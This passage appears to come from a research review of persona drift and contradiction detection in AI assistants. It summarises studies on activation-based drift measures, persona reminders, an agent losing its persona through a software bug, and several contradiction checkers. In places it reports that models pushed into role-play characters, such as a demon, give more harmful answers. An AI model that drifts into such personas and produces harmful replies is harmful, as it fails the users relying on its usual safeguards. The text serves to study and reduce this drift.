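Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, also found that drift depends on content, using the activations of three open models. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations while it answered a fixed set of questions. They subtracted the average over these characters from the average for the model's normal assistant behaviour. The result is a direction $v$, the Assistant Axis. For a reply with average activations $h$, the projection

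$$a = \langle h, v \rangle$$

is high when the model is acting as its usual assistant self and lower when it is playing someone else.

Another model then played the user in 100 conversations on each of four topics, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The projection stayed in the normal range during help with coding and writing. It fell in all three models during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

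This need not conflict with the drift after coding sessions. Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding questions, while Ding and colleagues measured replies only after switching from coding to a personal question.

The wording of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. We would expect roughly this if each message mostly sets the position afresh, because the size of the move also depends on where the previous reply was. Earlier turns may still matter indirectly, since they affect what the user writes.

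Harmful replies are more likely after a low projection, but the projection alone doesn't show which replies will be harmful. The researchers gave models a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often a harmful answer followed, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

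To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value $\tau$ for the projection:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1, $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 3, this adds $2v$ and raises the projection to 5. A projection above 5 stays as it is. On prompts that use role-play to elicit harmful answers, the method cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. It probably wouldn't have prevented the walnut cake, though, because a model can suggest cake while still behaving like an assistant.

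### When to remind a model, and of what

Reminders don't require access to a model's activations. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about school. After every fourth turn, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. The system prompt called for moderate or strong symptoms, so a falling score means the model is drifting from the persona.

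Some reminders followed a fixed schedule of three per conversation, and others came only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. Each reminder contained either the full persona description, a two-sentence request to remember the persona, or a new instruction about the behaviours that had changed. Each reminder stayed in the model's context only for its next reply.

| Reminder | Timing | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Decline slowed by |
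|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| full persona | fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| full persona | when drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| short request | fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| short request | when drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| specific instruction | when drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages refer to the decline after turn 8, when the first reminders could take effect. Leins and colleagues found no evidence that waiting for drift worked better than a fixed schedule. Waiting also led to more reminders with the full persona or the short request. The median conversation received four or five, compared with three on the schedule.

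The effect of a reminder seems to wear off quickly. In the conversations with a fixed schedule, the score fell by about 5 points over each four-turn stretch without a reminder and changed by less than 1 point over each stretch with one. Part of this difference comes from the steep decline before the first reminder.

The specific instructions did far better than the rest. A monitoring model saw the rating for each symptom and wrote two to four sentences about what to change. But the same 18 ratings made up the final score, so the monitor was in effect guiding the student toward a better score.

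Without reminders, the persona was still fading at turn 28, but drift in the coding sessions appeared early and then levelled off, as did the KL-based drift that Dongre and colleagues measured. These findings may be compatible, because a coding session can include hundreds of steps before its first checkpoint, and a decline like the persona's could be over by then.

Ding and colleagues also tested reminders. A reminder of about 78 tokens raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. They also ran a control that the ADHD study lacked, using reminders of the same form about unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres. These raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the benefit came from the interruption rather than its content. The real reminder also told the model that it has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly states the desired answer to a question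 about its favourite language. On the four strict formats, pass rates were similar, at 89.4% with the unrelated reminder and 90.2% with the real one.

The ADHD results suggest that in the museum chat, the message "the cake contains walnuts, so replace it" would work better than "remember what you promised". However, a monitor has to detect that the cake contains walnuts before it can write the first message.

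### When the software drops the instruction

In February 2026, someone greeted a personal agent named Paul on Discord. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, replied by referring to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the failure to the software that connected the model to the user. The software included Paul's persona in the system prompt only on the first turn of a session, though it kept sending the conversation history. In a test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second.

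To reproduce the failure, Fraile Navarro ran sessions with the persona either on every turn or only on the first. The agent received between 1 and 15 automated messages telling it to check for tasks, and then a greeting from a person. None of the 20 sessions with the persona on every turn failed, but 37 of the 40 with it only on the first turn did, for instance because the agent treated the greeting as part of another conversation. A single automated message was enough for a session to fail, and more messages did not make failure more likely.

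Losing the persona did not always cause a failure. Right after a human conversation full of details about Paul, the agent stayed in character in all 20 sessions. That conversation differed from the automated messages in both form and content, so we can't tell which difference protected the agent. Putting the persona back in the system prompt prevented the failure in all 10 sessions.

Some agents went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them. But when the user then asked "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, and the other 17 answered as Claude. All 17 agents that had the persona on every turn answered as Paul. These counts use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar result (0 of 18 and 15 of 17). All the experiments used one model and one software setup.

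### What each measurement would miss

A rule-based test gives the same result every time, but it checks only what the rule covers. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, even the answers that passed the format check were several times longer after real session text than after filler, a difference that a rule about word counts would have caught.

Activation projections don't interrupt the conversation or depend on a judge's opinion, but computing them requires access to the model's internals. A single direction also captures only part of what the model is doing. The Assistant Axis reflects only the largest of the differences between characters that Lu and colleagues identified, and all those differences together accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations in ordinary chats.

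Probe questions can reveal a problem that hasn't come up in the conversation, such as Paul's changed identity. But a probe also draws the model's attention to the commitment, as asking about the museum's closing day does. Leins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models described their persona consistently when asked, but their spontaneous behaviour moved away from it.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, score probe answers without a rule or a judge. In their simulations, one model plays a client with an invented persona, and another plays an adviser. The client answers questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation and again at turn $t$. An embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, converts the answers $A^{(0)}$ and $A^{(t)}$ into vectors. Drift is

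$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\big(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\big)$$

Drift is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The measure can't distinguish a failure from a reasonable change. For example, an anxious client who feels better after good advice should answer differently. The measure may also miss a small edit that reverses the meaning, because "I avoid nuts" and "I don't avoid nuts" share almost all their words.

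Judges can assess tone and implied meaning, but the result may depend on which judge researchers choose. When Ding and colleagues had five judge models score answers from the 57 sessions, the average drift gap ranged from −0.116 to 0.166 depending on the judge, so at least one judge scored the answers as more assistant-like after the real sessions than after filler. However, the judges consistently rated Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In the ADHD study, the four judges agreed closely, but they were the same four models that had played the student, so they may share blind spots.

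Luo and Laban compared how often a judge model and human annotators found echoing, in which one speaker takes over the other's role. In ordinary simulations, annotators found it in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models, and they found more of it than the judge did for eight of the nine pairs. When the researchers labelled each message in the history as the model's own or its partner's, the annotators found no echoing, while the judge reported it in 3% to 24% of conversations.

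## How does a check of each new statement against earlier ones work?

The most direct way to find a contradiction is to put the new statement next to each earlier one and test whether the two conflict. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, describe a simple version. Let $u_n$ be the new statement and $S$ the set of earlier statements by the same speaker. A classifier $f$ reads two statements and returns the probability that they contradict each other. The new statement's score is the highest probability over all the pairs:

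$$\hat y = \max_{u_i \in S} f(u_i, u_n)$$

The software flags the statement if the score exceeds a threshold (0.5 by default). It can also list the earlier statements with high scores, which shows where the conflict is.

In turn 38 of the museum chat, the check might produce the following scores, which are invented for illustration.

| Earlier statement | "On Monday, start at the museum" | "Finish with a slice of walnut cake" |
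|---|---|---|
| "The museum is closed on Mondays" (turn 4) | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| "I'll keep your meals free of nuts" (turn 4) | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| "The old town is lovely in the morning" (turn 17) | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.96 | 0.44 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the software catches the museum visit but misses the cake. A threshold of 0.4 would catch both, but it would also flag more of the harmless statements elsewhere in the chat.

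The classifier reads only two statements at a time, so the 33 turns between turn 4 and turn 38 don't affect the museum's score of 0.96. Adding earlier statements can't lower the maximum either, so any contradiction the check catches in a short conversation would also be caught in a longer one. Per-step signals, by contrast, reflect turn 4 only if it influenced the assistant's probabilities. The pairwise check doesn't use those probabilities, so it can catch a mistake that the assistant makes with complete confidence.

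### From persona facts to rewritten dialogues

Welleck and colleagues built Dialogue NLI to train such a classifier. They started from conversations in which people played characters, each with a short written persona. Annotators reduced each persona sentence to a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog), and the researchers matched these triples to lines of the conversations. They labeled two sentences with the same triple as entailment, and two sentences with conflicting triples, such as one with "short" and one with "tall", as a contradiction.

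This gave about 310,000 training pairs, and the best classifier labelled 92.5% of a human-checked test set correctly. Another classifier scored 90.0% after training on these dialogue pairs, but only 47.0% after training on pairs based on image captions.

They then used the best classifier to choose replies. A chatbot scored a list of candidates, and the software compared each candidate with the chatbot's persona. If $s_i$ is a candidate's original score and $c_i$ is the classifier's highest confidence that it contradicts a persona sentence (0 if it finds no contradiction), the new score is

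$$s_i' = s_i - \lambda\,(s_1 - s_k)\,c_i$$

Here $s_1$ is the highest original score and $s_k$ is the $k$-th highest. Welleck and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 10$. Suppose the method checks travel plans against turn 4, and the original scores are 0.50 for the museum plan, 0.30 for the park plan and 0.05 for the tenth candidate. If the classifier is 0.95 confident that the museum plan contradicts turn 4, that plan's new score is $0.50 - 0.45 \times 0.95 \approx 0.07$, and the software chooses the park plan.

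On tests with many contradictory candidates, re-ranking cut the share of contradictory top choices from 32.5% to 9.0% for statements about what a character has, and from 17.6% to 4.1% for likes and dislikes. The evidence from live chats was weaker. After adjusting for strict and lenient raters, the researchers estimated that 25% of replies were contradictory without re-ranking and 16% with it, but the standard deviations of these estimates were 8 and 6 points. The software checked replies only against the persona, not against the chatbot's own earlier replies.

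Nie and colleagues extended the task to whole conversations. Crowd workers continued existing dialogues so that the last line contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. The resulting dataset, DECODE, contains 17,713 contradictory dialogues. The researchers used it to train two classifiers based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. One read the whole dialogue at once, and the other compared pairs of statements.

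| Test | Accuracy with the whole dialogue | Accuracy with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| dialogues that people wrote | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| conversations between people and chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| dialogues without the contradicted turns | 34.4% | 78.4% |

In the last test, the researchers deleted the turns that the final line contradicted, so the correct answer was always "no contradiction". The whole-dialogue classifier still predicted a contradiction about two thirds of the time. It had apparently learned to recognize the wording of deliberately contradictory lines, which would explain why it did so much worse on chatbots' own contradictions.

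Half the dialogues in the first two tests ended in a contradiction, but contradictions are much rarer in complete conversations. Nie and colleagues also ran the pairwise check on the full chatbot transcripts, which contained 381 contradictions among 8,933 utterances. The check found 74.3% of the contradictions (about 283), but only 23.9% of its alarms were correct, and about 900 were false. Some workers had deliberately provoked the chatbots into contradicting themselves, so the proportion of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary use.

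The check was more reliable when averaged over many replies. Each chatbot's average score correlated at 0.81 with the share of its replies that people marked as contradictory. A developer could therefore use the check to compare chatbots even if many of the replies it flagged were not contradictory.

The researchers also used the check to choose among 40 sampled replies from a chatbot. Measured by the same check, contradictions fell from 29.0% to 1.1%. But human judges still found contradictions in 25.6% of the chosen replies, compared with 31.8% before. Choosing replies with a low contradiction score also favours contradictions that the classifier misses, so the same classifier can't reliably measure the improvement.

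For *CDCONV*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) first read 200 conversations with two Chinese chatbots, each about 30 turns long, and found roughly one contradiction per conversation on average. In 54% of the contradictions, a reply conflicted with the conversation history. In 18%, the chatbot confused its role with the user's. Another 16% were replies that contradicted themselves, such as "No, I only have a daughter" in answer to whether the speaker had children. Comparing a reply with earlier ones wouldn't catch a reply that contradicts only itself.

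They then created 11,660 two-turn conversations by trying to provoke the chatbots into contradicting themselves, for example by asking the same question in different words. A Chinese version of RoBERTa detected contradictions with 75.7% accuracy when it read only the chatbot's two replies. Adding the user's messages raised this to 78.6%, and using a separate classifier for each type of contradiction raised it to 80.4%.

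Reading the whole conversation therefore helped here, although it hurt on the chatbot conversations in DECODE's tests. One likely reason is that two turns contain little irrelevant text. The training and test conversations also came from the same chatbots, so a classifier that relied on quirks of their wording could still score well.

*Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds explanation and repair to contradiction detection. One language model decides whether a dialogue contains a contradiction and explains where it is, and a second uses the explanation to rewrite the dialogue. Fine-tuning raised the detection accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 63.8% to 97.4%. But ChatGPT wrote the contradictory dialogues, while the consistent ones came from existing collections, so some of the gain may come from learning to tell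 the sources apart. The contradictory dialogues also averaged only four sentences.

In the best case, rewriting reduced the share of dialogues that the detector flagged from 49.3% to 3.9%. The rewritten versions probably kept much of ChatGPT's wording, so the detector can't have relied on style alone. Still, the researchers measured the improvement with their own detector, and DECODE's re-ranking results show how much such a measure can exaggerate an improvement.

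One of their methods changes both of the conflicting statements. That wouldn't work in a live chat, because the traveller has already read turn 4. The assistant would have to either change the Monday plan before sending it or openly correct what it said earlier.

People wrote the contradictions in DECODE's training data, and Wen and colleagues had ChatGPT invent theirs. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) instead collected contradictions from dialogue models' replies. In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, they report that this data substantially improved methods for suppressing contradictions.

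### How well do current models find conflicts?

Most of the classifiers above are much smaller than today's assistants, but larger models can also miss conflicts between distant messages. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) tested 16 models on conflicts between a user's own requests. In its example, a user asks for a trip for his wife and kids, and later wants a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show.

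The models had to classify each new message as normal, an explicit revision or an implicit conflict. On average, they recognised 25% of the implicit conflicts. Kimi K2.6 did best with 53.3%, while Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 40.0% and GPT-5.5 only 11.7%. When the models replied to the user without instructions to look for conflicts, they recognised the problem in an average of 19.8% of their replies.

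These conflicts depend on unstated expectations, so they are harder to detect than a visit to a closed museum. They are also the user's conflicts, and a model might be better or worse at detecting its own. Training for the task seems to help. After training on 2,487 synthetic examples, a model with 4 billion parameters outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 on the researchers' full benchmark.

### What 200 comparisons do to the false-alarm rate

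By turn 38, an assistant may easily have made 200 separate statements. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of harmless pairs, and these errors are independent. With an error rate of $p$ per pair and $m$ earlier statements, the chance that a harmless new statement triggers at least one alarm is

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs, checking each new statement against 200 earlier ones would trigger an alarm for $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$ of harmless statements. An error rate of 0.1% reduces this to 18%. To get it down to 1%, the classifier could make only about one error in every 20,000 harmless pairs. A plan with ten new statements needs 2,000 comparisons, so even at an error rate of 0.1%, a harmless plan would trigger an alarm 86% of the time.

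A real classifier's errors aren't independent. A statement with unusual wording might produce several false alarms at once, and if errors cluster like this, a classifier that is wrong about 1% of pairs raises alarms on fewer statements. The 87% is therefore probably too high. Still, comparing a statement with more earlier ones can only increase the number of alarms.

Because contradictions are rare, even a moderate false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose one reply in 30 contains a contradiction, roughly the rate Zheng and colleagues found. Suppose also that each reply makes one statement and the check catches 90% of contradictions.

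| Earlier statements compared | Error rate per pair | Harmless replies flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 87% | 3% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% | 15% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 76% |

In *Re3*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022) describe a system that writes stories of over 2,000 words. They wanted to detect when a story contradicted the initial description of a character, but warned that comparing every pair of statements could produce "a sea of false positive" contradictions. For a controlled test of three detectors, they made 200 combinations of a description and a story, half of them contradictory.

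| What the detector compares | AUROC |
|---|---|
| every sentence of the description with every sentence of the story | 0.528 |
| each sentence of the story with the most relevant sentence of the description | 0.610 |
| the description's and the story's values for the same attribute, such as a character's age | 0.684 |

The first detector, which checks every pair of statements and takes the highest score, did barely better than guessing, which would score 0.5. With this many pairs, the highest score in a consistent story is often as high as the highest score in a contradictory one. Some of the weakness may also come from the classifier, which was trained on general sentence pairs rather than stories. On the chatbot conversations in DECODE, a classifier trained on general pairs was 73.2% accurate, compared with 84.7% for one trained on DECODE.

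The second detector uses a search program to select the earlier statements most closely related to the new one, and the classifier compares only those. For the Monday plan, the search might select what the assistant said about the museum and about Mondays, and leave out the tram tickets. Reducing 200 comparisons to 10 makes a large difference in the calculation above. However, the search may leave out the statement that matters. "Walnut cake" and "free of nuts" have no word in common, so a search based on matching words could miss the promise, and then even a perfect classifier couldn't catch the contradiction.

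The pairs left after filtering are likely to be the hardest to judge. *Generation or Judgement?* (2026) examines a different task, finding which statement in a conversation caused an emotion. Extending the search from nearby statements to the whole conversation added 25 to 76 correct answers and 64 to 433 false ones. But between 86% and 94% of all the false answers still came from the nearby statements, which were harder to judge. Similarly, a classifier is more likely to misjudge two statements about museum opening times than one about a museum and one about a tram ticket. Filtering could therefore raise the error rate per pair and help less than the table suggests.

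The third detector, which needs a stored record of each character's attributes, did best, but its score of 0.684 is still low. Yang and colleagues found that the correction step made little difference to readers' ratings of the stories. The correction step also sometimes made unwanted changes.

### Sentences that don't make sense alone

A pairwise check ignores the text between two statements, but that text is sometimes needed to understand them. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot which animals it likes, and it answers "Dogs, cats". When the user then asks which animals it dislikes, it names cats. The replies contradict each other, but "Dogs, cats" expresses a preference only together with the question it answers.

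Missing context can also create a false alarm. Another user asks whether the chatbot likes noodles, and it replies that it loves rice. The user asks, "Don't you like noodles?", and the chatbot answers, "I dislike!" Without the user's questions, the chatbot seems to both love and dislike rice.

Nie and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with pronouns that refer to something the other speaker mentioned. The problem is especially likely to affect instructions the assistant has accepted. If the traveller writes "Keep every answer under 100 words" and the assistant replies "Sure", a check of only the assistant's own statements covers the word "Sure" but not the 100-word limit.

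A check can store each reply with the other speaker's preceding message, or rewrite each statement so that it makes sense alone, such as "The assistant will keep every answer under 100 words". In *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), a language model splits each reply into short claims, using the earlier conversation to replace pronouns with what they refer to and make implied claims explicit. The researchers report that using this context substantially improved contradiction detection.

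Rewriting can introduce mistakes. If the assistant wrote "It closes at five" about the castle and the model replaces "It" with "the museum", the classifier will check a claim that the assistant never made. People don't always agree on the claims either. When three annotators edited lists of claims for Lewis and colleagues, their lists mostly matched, with an average F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means identical lists.

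Comparing two statements may take some reasoning even when each is self-contained. In one conversation that Zheng and colleagues' classifiers got wrong, a chatbot says it works two or three hours a day and later gives its hours as 8:30 am to 6:30 pm. To detect the conflict, a checker has to work out that those hours make a ten-hour day. Other conflicts arise only when three or more statements are taken together, so comparing statements two at a time can't detect them.

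A classifier may also confuse mentioning a claim with making it. Suppose the assistant writes, "The leaflet says the museum opens on Mondays, but that's wrong." This sentence agrees with turn 4, but the words "the museum opens on Mondays" contradict it when read alone. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this problem in a group of AI agents. In one comparison on a travel task, agents that shared all their messages had an error score 0.144 higher than agents that shared none, but that score included errors that an agent only mentioned. When the score included only what the agents asserted, the difference was −0.016 (95% interval −0.048 to 0.016).

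## How can a conversation's commitments be recorded and kept current?

A commitment record stores each earlier claim, rewritten to make sense on its own, along with the turn it came from and whether it still stands. The record needs the turn and status because even a rewritten claim from turn 9 may be out of date by turn 38.

After every turn of the museum chat, a language model extracts the claims, and the software adds them to the record. By turn 38, the record might look like this:

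| Turn | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The museum is closed on Mondays | stands |
| 4 | The assistant will keep the traveller's meals free of nuts | stands for the whole trip |
| 9 | The castle closes at five | replaced in turn 15 |
| 15 | The castle closes at six | stands |
| 20 | The 12th is a Monday | stands |

Before the assistant sends turn 38, the software extracts two new claims from the draft, that Monday starts at the museum and that it ends with walnut cake. It retrieves the entries about the museum, Mondays and food, and a classifier or language model compares them with the draft. If an entry conflicts with the draft, the assistant can change the plan or openly correct what it said before. The software then updates the record from the version the traveller receives and marks any entries that version replaces.

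If the checker reads the retrieved entries together, it can also catch a conflict among three statements, such as one involving a plan to visit the museum "on the 12th". The comparison step is essential because a stored summary alone hardly changed consistency in the stories Chen and colleagues studied.

### Stored claims and the original conversation

Lewis and colleagues designed VISTA for assistants that answer from retrieved documents. It extracts the claims in a reply, including those the speaker only presupposes. For example, "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" becomes one claim about embroidery and another about what the speaker knew. A language model then labels each claim as verified or unverifiable, using the document and the claims stored from earlier turns.

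Next, VISTA sorts the unverifiable claims into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (mostly opinions and personal experiences), and abstentions such as "I don't know". It stores the verified and out-of-scope claims for later turns and discards the rest.

This would cause a problem in the museum chat. If the assistant gave the closing day from memory, with no document to support it, VISTA would probably label the claim as lacking evidence and leave it out of the record. That is reasonable for a record of established facts, but a commitment store in Hamblin's sense has to include whatever the assistant asserted, since the traveller may rely on a claim even if no one has verified it.

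To test VISTA on contradictions, Lewis and colleagues took 250 contradictory and 250 non-contradictory dialogues from Sato and colleagues' collection. In one example from that collection, a speaker has hurt a toe doing ballet, and the other person asks how often the speaker practises. Some of the models that generated the injured speaker's reply wrote that the speaker doesn't do ballet.

Sato and colleagues found suitable questions with a comparison much like removing turn 4 from the museum chat. For a question $u_q$ and an earlier statement $r$, they computed

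$$\frac{P(u_q \mid \text{context without the turns in between})}{P(u_q \mid \text{context without } r)}$$

The ratio is high when the question depends on the statement and not on what came after it. Eight models, including ChatGPT, then answered 4,350 of these questions, and three people judged each answer.

An answer counted as contradictory if at least two of three people thought so, and as non-contradictory only if all three found it consistent. The published counts imply that this rule excluded about 7,000 of the 34,800 answers (20%). The test therefore leaves out many ambiguous cases that a checker would face in real conversations.

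The dialogues also require very little memory. For 77% of the 10,503 contradictory answers, the question came immediately after the statement it asked about. The longest distance in the collection was five messages, which accounted for only 2% of these answers. If the 250 contradictory dialogues Lewis and colleagues sampled had the same proportions, only about five tested that distance.

They scored each setting with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of contradictions found):

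$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The default version of VISTA checks claims against the stored ones without showing the model the conversation. The table compares it with a version that adds the full dialogue, a version that replaces the stored claims with the dialogue, and a single prompt that asks a model to judge the reply.

| Model | Stored claims (default) | Stored claims and dialogue | Dialogue without stored claims | Single prompt |
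|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

The F1 of 1.6 comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which found only 2 of the 250 contradictions with the default version. Adding the dialogue history improved every model, by amounts ranging from 9.3 points for GPT-4o to 61.2 for GPT-5. Lewis and colleagues explain this with two claims about the assistant's brother, one that he lives in the city and the other that he lives out of town. Read alone, the claims could describe two brothers, but the conversation shows there is only one.

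The instructions may also have contributed to the low default scores. They define a contradicted claim as one that the reference text contradicts, but these dialogues have no reference text. Another line lets the model check the stored claims for contradictions, but a model that followed the definition strictly would rarely label a claim as contradicted. This might help explain why GPT-5 found only 15.2% of contradictions with the default version, compared with 62.4% for GPT-4o.

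Removing the stored claims while keeping the dialogue lowered Llama's score by 23.6 points and DeepSeek's by 22.7, but GPT-4o's by only 5.8, Qwen's by 4.7 and GPT-5's by 1.0. A strong model can evidently find the relevant statement in a short conversation without stored claims. This test doesn't show whether GPT-5 could still do so when the statement is 34 turns back.

Llama's 67.0 with a single prompt is only 0.3 points above the 66.7 that flagging every dialogue would score. GPT-5's best result also depends on half the dialogues being contradictory. Given the stored claims and the dialogue, it wrongly flagged 36 of the 250 non-contradictory dialogues. If only one reply in 30 were contradictory, as in the chats that Zheng and colleagues read, about 17% of its alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

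### A graph of who said what

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) stores claims as a graph. A language model turns each claim into a subject, a relation and an object, such as (museum, opens at, ten). The subject and object become nodes, and the relation becomes an edge that records the turn number and several labels. One label gives the kind of information, such as a definition, an effect or a quantity. Another gives the intent, which can be a statement, advice or a hypothetical.

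A third label marks the property as exclusive or additive. An exclusive property allows only one value, so a museum that opens at ten can't also open at nine on the same day. An additive property allows several, so a museum can have both a café and a sculpture garden. Without this label, a checker might flag every new feature of the museum as contradicting the last one.

The graph works only if the software recognises when two names refer to the same thing. It merges a new subject with an existing node if the cosine similarity of their embedding vectors is at least 0.80. Without this merging, the correlation between SKG-Eval's scores for whole conversations and human ratings fell from 0.74 to 0.67 on MultiChallenge.

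Still, no single threshold will suit every pair of names. Two different museums could have similar names, and "the museum" may not look much like "the Rijksmuseum". The paper's example also departs from the rule, keeping "metabolic rate" and "metabolism" as separate nodes despite giving them a similarity of 0.88.

The software checks for contradictions by comparing new edges with older ones that share a node. It runs several detectors in order and stops when one finds a contradiction.

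| Detector | Fires when | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| negation | only one relation contains a word like "not", and the objects are similar | 0.95 |
| antonym | the relations are listed opposites, such as "increases" and "decreases" | 0.88 |
| number | the relations are similar, but the numbers differ | 0.92 |
| exclusive property | the relations nearly match, but the objects differ and only one value is possible | higher the more the objects differ |
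| remaining difference | the relations are fairly similar, and the objects are somewhat different | at least 0.45 |

After the antonym check, the software drops pairs with different intents, pairs too dissimilar to compare, and new claims that only add detail.

This method would probably miss both contradictions in turn 38. The promise connects the assistant to nut-free meals, and the plan connects Monday to walnut cake, so the edges may not share a node. The closing day and the plan share the museum, but the closing day is a statement and the plan is advice, so the software drops the pair unless "closed on" and "start at" are on its list of opposites. It would do better if the assistant said outright that the museum is open on Mondays, provided the list includes "open" and "closed".

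False alarms are also likely. If the extractor stores two ticket prices, 12 euros for adults and 6 for children, under the same node, the number detector could report a conflict. The last detector in the table is even riskier because its published conditions don't require an exclusive property, so it could flag the café and the sculpture garden as a conflict. Shil and Samui mention an additional exclusivity guard, but they don't include it in their list of detectors or in the order in which the detectors run.

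One of the paper's worked examples shows how much such an alarm can lower a turn's score. A conversation about skipping breakfast moves on to carbohydrates, and the new claim contradicts nothing. The last detector still flags the turn with a confidence of 0.45, which gives it a logic score of $1 - 0.45 = 0.55$. Under the paper's rules, any logic score below 0.60 caps the turn's overall score at 0.40. The passing mark is 0.60, so the turn should fail, although the paper calls the penalty mild and says the turn passes. Since the detector's confidence is never below 0.45, every turn it flags would fail.

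### Telling a revision from a contradiction

Before running the detectors, SKG-Eval looks for words such as "change", "replace" and "instead" in the user's message. If a user asks the assistant to change a slogan, SKG-Eval leaves the old slogan out of the comparison, so the new one doesn't count as a contradiction.

The filter depends heavily on wording. It wouldn't exempt a traveller's message that says "nuts are fine after all", because the message contains none of the words that Shil and Samui list. It also checks only the user's message, so it doesn't exempt the assistant's own corrections. If the assistant wrote that the museum's website now lists Monday hours, the software could count this as a contradiction.

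The paper also gives two incompatible accounts of what happens to the old slogan. In the main text, the exemption lasts for one turn, so the old slogan would return to the comparison on the next turn, and an assistant that repeated the new slogan could trigger an alarm. In an appendix, the software marks the old claim as deprecated, which would avoid the problem. A record like the one for the museum chat needs the second approach, because later replies shouldn't be checked against a claim that has been replaced.

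### Does the graph help in long conversations?

Shil and Samui compared SKG-Eval's scores with human ratings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the conversations in the same order. Their strongest baseline was GPT-4o, which read the full history before rating each reply. For whole conversations on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, the correlation with human ratings was 0.73 for SKG-Eval and 0.66 for GPT-4o. The difference was larger on MultiChallenge, where the correlations were 0.74 for SKG-Eval and 0.61 for GPT-4o.

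Shil and Samui then grouped the MultiChallenge conversations by length, from 2–5 turns to more than 30. They report that SKG-Eval's correlation stayed stable as conversations got longer, while the baselines' fell. It isn't clear where the long conversations came from, because Shil and Samui kept the benchmark's user messages and generated only new replies, which can't add turns. Conversations in Gosai and colleagues' spoken adaptation of MultiChallenge have only three to eight turns. If the original conversations are about as long, the groups from 11 turns upwards would be empty.

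According to the paper's abstract, SKG-Eval also has better recall of long-range inconsistencies, but the detection test measures F1 by type of contradiction instead of recall by distance. SKG-Eval averaged 79.8, compared with 60.4 for GPT-4o with the full history. The test used six scripted sessions, each designed around a particular mechanism, so the scores come from very few examples. In one session, the software is supposed to detect a conflict between "I wash dirty dishes" and "I sweep the kitchen floor", but the same person can do both.

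In another comparison, SKG-Eval ranked six language models in the same order as people did. Third and fourth place were 0.001 apart, so a few different replies might have reversed them. The paper reports a Kendall's τ of 0.73 for the ranking by a language model judge, but its published scores produce a τ of 0.33. The corrected figure would make SKG-Eval's advantage look larger, though six models are too few to establish its size.

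Shil and Samui call the method "quasi-deterministic", but their cost table lists it as deterministic. Once the extractor has listed the claims, the remaining steps give the same score every time. But the extractor is a language model, and much of the result depends on its labels, such as whether opening hours are exclusive and how important each claim is.

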